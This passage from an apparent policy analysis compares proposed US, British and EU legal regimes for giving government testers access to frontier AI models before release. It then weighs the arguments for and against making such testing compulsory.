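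A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest. It would require developers that use more than a set level of computing power to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would run the tests, so the US center's experience might go unused.

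| Proposal | Who gets access | Must testing come before release? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | US center, by voluntary agreement | No | Passed by House Science Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No; reports at least every six months | In House committee |
| Anthropic draft | Registered private evaluators | No clear rule; periodic evaluations | Under revision |
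| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | Proposed, not enacted |

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them after 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That leaves them four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto, so most bills will need some Republican support and Trump's consent.

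Trump's position is uncertain. In early 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and the FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new under secretary. Jay Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks within 120 days of early October (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so around the start of February it may show what Trump would sign. A law establishing the center looks the most likely of these measures, since it has support from both parties and imposes no obligations. Compulsory government testing before release looks the least likely.

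Congress could help sooner, without passing a law, if a committee demanded the texts of the testing agreements. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena documents and that lawmakers have already promised investigations of AI companies.

### British proposals

British politicians have promised legislation, but there does not appear to be a government bill that would require companies to share models. Labour's plan to establish the institute in law would have supported voluntary testing, much like the House Science Committee's bill.

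Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would require AI businesses to accept audits by accredited third parties. The bill would not give the institute a right to test models before release, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

A British duty to provide access would have to be tied to something Britain controls, most likely the right to offer a model to British customers. It might help if Washington only asked a company to withhold access, because the company could reply that British law required it. It would not help against a binding American order. A company could also respond to the duty by launching later in Britain or not at all. Labour has the votes in the Commons to pass such a law, so the main obstacle is the government's reluctance.

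### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act already gives access a legal basis. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

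The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access through the usual software interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

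The Commission may use these powers to evaluate a model when the company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The powers don't provide for routine testing before release, and the Act sets no minimum window before launch. A European official could therefore have much stronger legal powers than a British tester but see a new model later than the tester does.

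However, the Act provides that any reference to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, means the Commission itself, so renaming or dissolving the unit would leave the powers intact. It is unclear how willingly a new Commission would use them, and the enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes changing the classified process under Executive Order 14409 rather than creating a new duty to share models. It wants research centers, including ones run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to assess the National Security Agency's standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The Federation considers the extra time and money manageable because the centers already have defense contracts,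 secure facilities and technical staff.

However, the assessors would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they might be reluctant to criticize the agency's tests.

The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on the functions an organization performs. Its main concern is fair treatment of companies that run critical infrastructure. If the criteria also covered allied governments' testers, the UK institute could apply for early access under them, without needing a minister to lobby for it. But participation would remain voluntary for developers, and a later president could revoke the order along with these additions.

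### The case for and against compulsion

The best argument for requiring testing by law is that voluntary testing covers only the companies that agree to it. A company that shares its models for testing may lose time to a rival that doesn't, while a law could apply the same delay to every company.

A compulsory four-week window would still delay useful products, including tools for repairing security flaws, as well as dangerous ones. Companies may also avoid places with demanding rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union months later than in the United States after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. That dispute was about personal data, but a testing law could have the same effect.

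Legal requirements might also make companies less helpful. The most productive testing in 2025 involved regular meetings and internal documents on known weaknesses. A law can require "all other information reasonably necessary", as the FRONTIER Act does, but a company facing fines of up to $1 million a day may have its lawyers decide what is reasonable. This objection is serious but probably not decisive, since a company can also become guarded under a voluntary agreement.

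Fixed rules can become outdated quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law. Anthropic's draft is more rigid, because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, as Hashim points out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring access and leaving the choice of tests to the testers.

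A statute can also go unused. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for clients. If the bill became law at the end of March 2027 and the department took the full 180 days allowed for the rules before licensing a verifier, the duty might not begin until late September 2028, less than four months before the next presidential term. If the department licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

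These objections are weaker against a narrow duty to announce each planned release and give government testers a fixed number of days with the model. Agreements would set the testing methods. A hostile government could still ignore the results or leave the testers short of staff. But ending the duty would take a vote in Congress, whereas the White House interrupted British testing in September 2026 by making a request.
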